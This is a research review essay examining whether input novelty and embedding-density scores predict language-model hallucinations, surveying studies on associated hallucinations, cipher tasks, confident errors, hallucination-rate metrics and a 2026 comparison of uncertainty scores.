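*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If so, even a score based on a well-chosen direction in those states would mainly detect recall. The study divides false answers into two kinds. An associated hallucination draws on a real link to the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. An unassociated hallucination has little connection to the subject, as when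 a model guesses Portland as the birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about.

The researchers asked two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify a false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they labeled the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

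Associated hallucinations and correct answers relied on the same parts of the model at similar stages. Some of that similarity follows from the labeling, which selects errors that depend heavily on the name. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they disrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, which the labeling did not use.

They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. For the first three scores in the table, they trained a classifier on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers. The results are AUROCs for Llama.

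| Score | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five scores detected unassociated hallucinations well. For associated hallucinations, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity were no better than guessing, and the trained classifiers were only moderately better. Comparing several sampled answers for consistency also worked less well for associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.62, than for unassociated ones, with 0.84.

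A single AUROC for all errors can hide this gap. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors, so the answer's probability would have an overall AUROC of about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80. On a test where half the errors were associated hallucinations, its AUROC would be about 0.68.

The arrangement of the hidden states poses another problem for density scores. At the last token, the hidden states for unassociated hallucinations formed a distinct cluster, while those for associated hallucinations overlapped with those for correct answers. In a later layer, the average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) was about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations and 0.2 within each of the other groups. Hidden states with little information about the subject stayed close to what the shared prompt wording produced.

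*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar tendency in neural networks generally. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often converge toward a constant value. Unfamiliar names may therefore bunch together instead of scattering far from the reference sample. Unassociated hallucinations made up 60% of Llama's answers, so the mean of a random sample of these questions would probably lie near the cluster of those hallucinations. These hallucinations could then be closer to that mean than correct answers are. This is only a prediction, because the researchers did not test a density score. Still, a distinct cluster does not guarantee a large distance from the mean.

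The same overlap limited attempts to train the model to decline. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for associated hallucinations to only 33%.

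In these experiments, associated hallucinations were mostly a problem with well-known subjects. They accounted for about 1% of Llama's errors about the least popular people and 29% of its errors about the most popular. These proportions may be different elsewhere, because the experiments covered four types of fact about people and neither model reasoned before answering.

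## Strange prompts answered correctly and familiar ones answered wrongly

A warning based on input novelty can fail by rejecting a correct answer to a strange prompt or by letting through a false answer to an ordinary one. Both kinds of answer are easy to find. In 2023, GPT-4 could read sentences in which every word had its letters scrambled, and in 2026 an OpenAI agent solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Models also give wrong answers to ordinary questions, sometimes confidently and sometimes when they know the right answer. But models can do much worse on unusual tasks, as experiments with simple ciphers show. All these experiments used other kinds of novelty than distance in embedding space, such as odd spelling, rare tasks and facts the model had not learned, so they test the reasoning behind density scores but not the scores themselves.

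### Scrambled text

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters of every word in sentences from recent news and asked models to restore them. One sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", and GPT-4 recovered that Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters golf tournament. Scrambling drastically changes a language model's input, because misspelled words break into different tokens. Even so, GPT-4's restorations needed about 95% fewer single-character edits to match the originals than the scrambled sentences did.

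The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. They compared accuracy on these with accuracy on the original passages and on versions with random letters in place of the words. With scrambled passages, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy it gained from seeing the original instead of random letters. At that rate, a model that scored 95% with the original passage and 45% with random letters would score about 89% with the scrambled one.

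Other models handled the same strange text much worse. When the researchers scrambled the wording of math problems but left the worked examples intact, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. A warning triggered by scrambled text would have been far more useful for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

The text here was novel in its spelling and tokens. A model that recovers the original words may also produce final-layer embeddings close to those of the original sentence, so a density score might not flag the text.

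### Unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics that had no published answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own code, solved 49, and 46 without web access.

Although the answers were new, the questions were often close to published work. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. For example, one problem moved a black hole calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four. Removing web access had only a small effect, and Chandra and colleagues argue that this is because leading models have memorized much of the physics literature.

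An unpublished problem therefore need not be far from familiar text in embedding space, since its vocabulary, notation and method may all be familiar and only the combination new. The score would also depend heavily on the reference sample. If the sample were trivia questions, all 50 problems would probably look unfamiliar, and a filter that rejected them would discard 49 correct answers to avoid one wrong one. Few of the problems might stand out if the sample were physics papers.

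Some of the other models' errors came from relying too heavily on familiar material. On the black hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data. It did not make that mistake without web access. In these cases, resemblance to known work contributed to the errors, which is the opposite of what the novelty hypothesis predicts.

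The study also shows how much testing a warning score depends on correct labels. The researchers at first thought Astra had failed several more problems, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions, so most of Astra's apparent errors were correct answers.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

The best evidence that unusual inputs cause errors comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that a model trained to predict the next word of Internet text should do better when the task is common or the correct answer is probable, even if a fixed rule determines that answer.

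Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same method decodes every shift, but some shifts are much more common in online text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is a natural choice for explaining the cipher.

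The researchers told each model which shift they had used, gave an example and asked it to decode 100 news sentences. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts, it got less than 3% right.

They also varied the probability of the answer and of the input. They made improbable sentences by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the result, which produced strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

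| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift cipher | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Task | Sort a list of words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Restore a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
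| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why an answer's probability matters even when only one answer is correct:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second term would make no difference. With imperfect knowledge, several answers remain possible, and the more probable text has an advantage. For example, one sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". If the model's knowledge of the cipher favored "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position in ordinary text, then "own" would be 50 times as probable overall.

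When the cipher is less familiar to the model, the answer can be unrelated to the input. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This looks much like the failure of translation systems that produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source text.

These results support the idea that models are less reliable in unusual situations, but they give less support to a score based on the input. Encoded sentences look like strings of random letters whatever the shift, so their embeddings may well be about equally far from ordinary text. A filter that rejected all of them would discard mostly correct answers with a shift of 1 and almost only wrong ones with a shift of 2. Accuracy also fell from 51% to 13% when the decoded sentence was improbable rather than probable, although the researchers had checked that the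 encoded inputs were similar in probability.

The input's probability had a weaker and less consistent effect. It did not significantly affect GPT-4's performance at reversing sentences, forming acronyms or converting English to Pig Latin. The large effect on birthdays reflects the rarity of the facts themselves. In all these tests, "probability" meant how common a task or name was in Internet text, or the likelihood another language model assigned to a text.

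### Ciphers and reasoning models

Reasoning before answering removes many of these errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before replying, in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and only 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. On ciphers, however, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

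The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens to decode text shifted by 12 letters than text shifted by 13, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. In those cases, the rarity of the task predicted how many tokens o1 used but not whether it made a mistake.

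Later studies found similar weaknesses in models without extended reasoning, and some in models with it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a shift of 12, and the model's best exact-match score on natural text was 36%. In one example, the model decoded a phrase correctly after writing out each letter's replacement, but made errors when it encoded a phrase without doing so. *CipherBank* (2025) tested several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and none did well on every cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy with prompts that set out a strategy, and the gains were larger for less common shifts.

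The models in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026. Agents like those in the physics test can write and run code, and a few lines will decode any shift cipher, so a simple cipher is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for them. A prompt that was a good predictor of error for GPT-4 in 2023 may be of very little use in predicting a current agent's errors.

### Misconceptions and puzzles

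TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is an early example of models answering familiar questions wrongly. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. The researchers kept many questions because a version of GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, so the results overstate how often models err on everyday questions.

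Lin and colleagues argue that people often repeat these falsehoods online, so a model trained to imitate online text learns to repeat them too. If so, both the question and its false answer are familiar to the model.

A question can also look familiar but pose an unfamiliar problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96% on standard probability exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which require only elementary concepts. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host instead opens another door at random and it happens to be empty, switching wins only half the time. The two versions have different answers, but they differ by only a few words, so their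 averaged embeddings may be nearly the same.

Newer models have improved on such questions. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Its website used to include the claim that ordinary people outscored every tested model. The nine human participants averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable, then the top model, was listed at 81.9%. The site has since struck out both the claim and Claude Fable's score.

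### Confident errors despite knowledge

Missing knowledge cannot explain an error if the model has just answered the same question correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in small open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, put each one after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered wrongly.

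To find the confident errors, the researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold and would have been classed as reliable. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors from its instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

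These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, a story about two students taking an exam. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

The experiment gives some support to the novelty hypothesis, because the added introductions made the prompts more unusual and caused errors that did not occur with the plain questions. But each introduction was the same for every question, including those the model still answered correctly, so it would probably raise all their density scores by a similar amount and not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured the model's certainty and its knowledge of the answer, not the prompt's distance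 in embedding space.

*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by the same two properties, knowledge and certainty. The reasoning behind input novelty applies only to errors caused by missing knowledge. Scores based on the model's confidence also miss the errors it makes with high certainty.

### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Current models also sometimes fail on questions that almost anyone can answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 such prompts in groups of four close variants. They based each group on a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

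The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. A model that gets a prompt right on one try and wrong on the next can answer it, and the input density score is the same for both tries.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, on tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs has misread the picture, which has little to do with how familiar the question's wording is. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that scores on image tests often mix perception with language, knowledge and reasoning. Its 2,876 questions are easy for people and hard to answer from the text alone, and models still show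 consistent weaknesses on them.

The other 27% of errors are more relevant to familiar text. The test's text-only categories include manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, and following instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output. Such prompts can use simple words and still require an improbable answer, as the ciphers did. "Familiar" here means easy for people to understand. Kelly and colleagues chose questions for that quality, not for their position in any model's embedding space.

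### When a knowledge gap becomes a false statement

A model that has not learned an answer produces a falsehood only if it guesses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a small part of a model's training can determine whether it guesses. After general pretraining, developers tune a model on example questions and replies, some about facts it never learned. The model has no good way to work out those answers, so it reduces its training error by learning what kind of reply such questions tend to get. The researchers predicted that it would then give the same kind of reply to new questions it could not answer.

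To test this, they tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly gave that reply instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned at random, its tendency to decline did not depend on how unfamiliar a question was.

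The effect extended beyond declining to answer. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers made B the correct option for half of the unfamiliar tuning questions and C for the other half. After tuning, the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions moved toward an even split between B and C.

Rewards had a similar effect. In another experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options was worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When declining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it learned to decline them. In that case, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

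Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the original model's errors. For trivia, they sampled 12 answers to each question before tuning and counted how many were wrong. This tests for missing knowledge directly, whereas embedding distance is at best an indirect sign of it. They also drew the tuning and test questions from the same source, which kept the style constant. In their account, questions that go beyond the model's pretraining tend to produce plausible falsehoods, while prompts unlike the tuning examples tend to produce nonsense. If that is right, a density score fitted to the tuning examples should be better at catching nonsense than plausible falsehoods.

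Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience*, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

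Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026, and at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. It also lists 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can therefore have large gaps in its knowledge and still rarely fill them with false answers.

The rate is not the share of all replies that are false. The invented models below each answer 100 questions.

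| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| C | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% |

A's rate is six times B's, but they make the same number of false statements. C has the same rate as A but makes six times as many. The rate also counts errors that aren't guesses, such as misconceptions learned from the training text, so it doesn't measure only how readily a model guesses.

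Other organizations use the term "hallucination rate" differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Readers cannot compare either figure with Artificial Analysis's rate without knowing which questions OpenAI used and what the denominator was.

Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that do not penalize wrong answers. Its index deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

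The share of a model's replies that are false is the share of questions it fails to answer correctly multiplied by its hallucination rate. If two models each failed to answer 20% of questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 59% would give false replies to 11.8% of all questions, and one with a rate of 4% would do so for 0.8%. Even if a density score flagged exactly the questions each model failed to answer correctly, 59% of the flagged replies would be false for the first model and 4% for the second.

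## A 2026 comparison of uncertainty scores on four hallucination tests

In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 uncertainty scores, including density scores, for labeled replies from three small open models on four hallucination tests. They measured how well each score separated wrong replies from right ones, and the density scores were among the worst. On three of the tests, the Mahalanobis distances tended to be higher for right replies than for wrong ones, and on the fourth they did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence against using density scores as a general warning of hallucination. However, the study scored the replies rather than the prompts, and the reversal probably has different causes on different tests.

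### Models and scores

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023. The researchers had little choice of models because one of the tests has human labels only for replies that particular models had already written. Three models and four tests make 12 settings. In each setting, the researchers used about 1,000 examples to fit the scores that need fitting and about 2,000 others to evaluate the scores. Because of limited resources, they ran one of the 46 scores on only two of the tests.

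The comparison included three density scores. Two were the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, with web pages from C4 as the background sample. The third, robust density estimation, compresses the hidden states into fewer dimensions, then fits a Gaussian in a way that reduces the influence of outliers. The other scores included sequence probability, measures of agreement among ten sampled replies, and the model's evaluation of its own answer. The researchers also recorded the number of tokens in each reply to check whether the scores added information beyond length.

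The density scores compare the average of the hidden states over the reply's tokens with a reference sample from the same test. These hidden states depend on both the prompt and the reply, so the scores do not isolate input novelty.

The experiment also involved no distribution shift, because the reference sample and the evaluated replies came from the same test. In that respect it resembles ranking BBC article summaries against one another, where Ren and colleagues' distances showed no clear association with quality.

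### What counted as a wrong reply

The four tests define a wrong reply differently. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models source text and asked for a news summary, an answer to an everyday question, or a description of a restaurant or nightlife venue. Two people marked the parts of each reply that the source contradicted or did not support. For 91.8% of replies, they agreed on whether there was anything to mark. A true statement, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, counted as a hallucination if the source did not support it. Agnimo and colleagues treated a reply as wrong if it contained any marked passage.

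The other three tests come from *HalluLens*, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies. PreciseWikiQA asks short closed-book questions based on Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Agnimo and colleagues left out replies in which the model declined to answer. Bang and colleagues, who created the test, found that the judge assessed correctness accurately 95.56% of the time.

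LongWiki asks for at least a paragraph, for example on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, and the judge checks each against passages from Wikipedia. If a reply makes m claims and the passages support s of them, with s no more than 32, its quality is

F1@32 = 2s / (m + 32)

Quality is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are supported (s/m) and the number of supported claims divided by a fixed quota of 32 (s/32). Agnimo and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if its quality was below 0.5. A reply with ten claims, all supported, scores 20/42, or about 0.48, so it counts as wrong even though it contains no false statement. Replies with more claims can also pass with a smaller share of them supported. A reply with 19 claims, the average for Llama 2 13B, needs 13 supported claims (68%) to pass, while one with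 39, the average for Mistral 7B, needs only 18 (46%).

NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a printer from an invented brand. A reply counts as right if the model declines to describe the thing and wrong if it treats the thing as real. A wrong label therefore shows that the model failed to decline, but doesn't identify any particular invented statement.

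### Results

The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the three models. In every row, a higher score is meant to signal an error, so the sequence probability score is high when the model assigned its reply a low probability.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
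| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Reply length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.27 means that a wrong reply has a larger distance than a right one only 27% of the time, so larger distances tend to indicate right replies. A system that discarded the most unusual replies would mostly discard good ones, and the average quality of the rest would fall. The Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of −0.48 on RAGTruth, compared with 0 for discarding replies at random.

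Both Mahalanobis versions ranked among the five worst uncertainty scores in 10 of the 12 settings, and robust density estimation did so in 7. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using any of them by default without first checking them on the task.

Reversing the sign of the distance is not a reliable fix, because the right direction is known only after someone has labeled the replies, and it can change with the model. On RAGTruth, reversal would raise the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73, which is better than the average for any of the 46 scores. For Llama 2 13B on NonExistentRefusal, it would lower the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.40. On PreciseWikiQA, it would make little difference because the AUROC is close to 0.5.

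Other kinds of score also failed on some tests. One measure of agreement among sampled replies averaged 0.74 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.65 on LongWiki, but only 0.37 on RAGTruth. Two scores tied for the best average on RAGTruth, 0.69: one based on the model's attention weights and a count of the tokens in the reply.

### When wrong replies are the typical ones

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores fail because they measure how typical a reply is. A hallucinated reply comes from the same model as a correct one, so its hidden states need not be unusual. This explains why an AUROC might be close to 0.5, but an AUROC well below 0.5 requires wrong replies to be more typical than right ones.

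That can happen when most replies are wrong. The next table shows the share of wrong replies in each setting, the AUROC of reply length, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test | Model | Wrong replies | AUROC, reply length | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 67% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 62% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 57% | 0.75 | 0.23 |
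| PreciseWikiQA | Mistral 7B | 86% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| PreciseWikiQA | Llama 2 7B | 93% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PreciseWikiQA | Llama 2 13B | 87% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LongWiki | Mistral 7B | 89% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| LongWiki | Llama 2 7B | 74% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| LongWiki | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| NonExistentRefusal | Mistral 7B | 94% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| NonExistentRefusal | Llama 2 7B | 96% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
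| NonExistentRefusal | Llama 2 13B | 83% | 0.87 | 0.60 |

NonExistentRefusal fits this account best. The correct reply is a refusal, but refusals were rare and probably look very different from descriptions of an animal or a printer, so the score would rate them as unusual. Suppose a share p of the reference replies are refusals, and one direction separates them from the other replies. If nothing else varies along that direction, a refusal's squared Mahalanobis distance along it is (1 − p)/p. This is about 27 for Llama 2 7B, which refused 3.6% of the time, 15 for Mistral 7B (6.25%), and about 5 for Llama 2 13B (16.75%). The measured AUROCs follow the same order, with the strongest reversal in the model that refused least often.

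Right answers were also scarce on PreciseWikiQA, at 7% to 14% of the total, but the AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, so scarcity alone is not enough to produce a clear reversal. This is probably because right and wrong short answers look alike, since the correct general's name is no more unusual than another general's. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that a model's uninformed guesses had similar hidden states, which could have pulled the mean toward wrong answers. If that happened here, the effect was too small to clearly reverse the score. Scarcity is an even weaker explanation on RAGTruth, because at least a third of the replies were right.

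### Reply length as a second explanation

Averaging may be another cause, though this is an inference and the researchers don't propose it. The average of many tokens varies less than the average of a few, so a long reply should tend to lie closer to the mean of the reference sample. If long replies also contain more errors, wrong replies will have smaller distances.

Suppose that along one direction, replies differ from one another with a variance of 1, and the tokens within a reply vary independently around its own center with a variance of 100. The variance of an averaged embedding is then

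1 + 100 / (number of tokens)

The expected squared distance is 2.0 for a reply of 100 tokens and 1.33 for one of 300 tokens, a third smaller, whatever the replies contain. In a single direction, the shorter reply would be farther from the mean only about 56% of the time, but over 100 independent directions it would be farther about 98% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so the actual effect would be weaker.

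Long replies in RAGTruth contain more errors. When Agnimo and colleagues divided Llama 2 13B's replies into five groups by length, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Some increase is likely under the labeling rule, which counts a reply as wrong if it has even one marked passage. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence replies and 85% of eighteen-sentence replies would contain at least one.

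The differences among the three models also fit the explanation. Length predicted errors best for Llama 2 13B, where the Mahalanobis distance was most reversed, and worst for Llama 2 7B, where the distance was least reversed.

Length also affects how well probability detects hallucinations. Correcting sequence probability for length, as perplexity does, lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.44 on RAGTruth and from 0.67 to 0.43 on NonExistentRefusal. The correction made almost no difference on LongWiki, where many replies ran up to the length limit.

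Agnimo and colleagues' own analysis of length is less conclusive. Within the five RAGTruth groups, reply length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so most of its predictive value came from differences between groups. Sequence probability remained useful within the groups for Mistral 7B, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75, but was near or below chance for both Llama models. They conclude that length does not explain the performance of all the scores. They do not discuss density scores within the groups, which would most directly test the averaging explanation.

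### Length or type of task

Reply length in RAGTruth is also tied to the type of task. The descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues were about a third longer on average than the answers to questions, and far more of them contained errors. Niu and colleagues report at least one hallucination in 95% of Llama 2 13B's descriptions, compared with 40% of its answers and 31% of its summaries. The models often mishandled the structured data about each business, and some took a blank field to mean "no".

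The descriptions also share a subject and a format, so their embeddings may lie close together and look typical. To see how much this could matter, imagine a score that detects only whether a reply is a business description, and gives all descriptions the same low value and all other replies the same high value. Its AUROC would be

0.5 − ½ × (share of wrong replies that are descriptions − share of right replies that are descriptions)

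For Llama 2 13B, descriptions make up 58.6% of the wrong replies and 3.9% of the right ones, which gives a calculated AUROC of 0.23. The measured AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was also 0.23. The calculated and measured values were 0.29 and 0.24 for Mistral 7B, and 0.32 and 0.33 for Llama 2 7B.

The match shows that a distance that only separated the types of task would be enough to produce a reversal of about this size, even if it could not distinguish correct from incorrect replies within any task. The pooled correlations in the news summarizer study had the same weakness. The match does not prove that the distance works this way, and the calculation uses the full set of replies, of which Agnimo and colleagues evaluated about two thirds. Reporting the results separately for summaries, answers and descriptions would show whether the distance distinguishes correct from incorrect replies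 within each task.

Reply length does not explain the LongWiki results well. Nearly all of Llama 2 13B's replies (99.45%) stopped at the 256-token limit, so they were almost all the same length. Length had an AUROC of 0.50, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35. The definition of an error may partly explain this. For this model, 1,879 of 1,999 replies had fewer than half the quota of supported claims, but only 1,262 had fewer than half their claims supported. Many replies were therefore counted as wrong because they made too few claims, even though at least half of those claims were supported. A reply full of specific names and dates may look less typical than a vague one, though this is only a guess.

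The averaging explanation fits NonExistentRefusal less well. Length predicted errors far better for Llama 2 13B (0.87) than for Llama 2 7B (0.57). If averaging caused the reversal, the distance should be more strongly reversed for the 13B model, but it was reversed only for the 7B model. Averaging may therefore contribute to the result on RAGTruth, but it cannot account for the results on all four tests.

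### Limits of the comparison

The models are small and old, and they got most of the closed-book questions wrong. In Bang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, itself a 2024 model, answered 53% of PreciseWikiQA questions correctly, while these three models answered about 7% to 13% correctly. If typical replies are wrong mainly because most replies are wrong, the reversal could weaken or disappear in a model that is usually right.

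Correct replies were also scarce. Llama 2 7B gave only 72 on NonExistentRefusal, so its AUROC there depends on those few refusals. The reversal on RAGTruth is based on a more even mix of correct and incorrect replies, and repeatedly resampling the data changed those AUROCs by only about 0.01.

Only RAGTruth has human labels. To check the judge on the other tests, Agnimo and colleagues repeated the labeling with a second language model, Qwen2.5 72B. The rankings of the scores stayed similar, with correlations of 0.906 to 0.995, but the labels were less stable. On LongWiki, the two judges agreed on whether a reply was wrong for only 72% of Mistral 7B's replies. Two judges can also share mistakes, and the researchers did not compare Qwen's labels with human ones.

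Finally, the researchers used one reference sample of 1,000 examples per task, which may be too small. These models' hidden states have at least 4,096 entries, but 1,000 examples can show variation in at most 999 directions. The fitted covariance matrix therefore has no information about most directions, and the distance may depend heavily on how the software handles them.

One combined score averages the percentiles of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, each measured against the fitting examples. Its AUROC was within about 0.01 of perplexity's in all 12 settings, even where distance alone gave a very different result. The distance percentile must therefore have been nearly constant, probably because almost every new reply lay farther from the mean than almost every reply used for fitting. Robust density estimation, which works in fewer dimensions, was also reversed on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal,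 so the small sample is unlikely to fully explain the reversals.

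## Distance scores rebuilt to track correctness

Density scores can predict errors much better once they are rebuilt. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, started with distances that were almost useless on most tests and ended with a detector that often beat sequence probability. But one of their main changes was to build the reference sample only from correct replies, so the score no longer measures how unfamiliar the input is. A 2026 detector that also borrows from novelty detection measures how close the model came to choosing a different word, which is a form of confidence. Both detectors are useful, but their success is not evidence that input novelty predicts hallucination.

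### Scoring tokens separately

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Three were for summarization (XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum). The other eight included trivia, multiple-choice exams, medical questions and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

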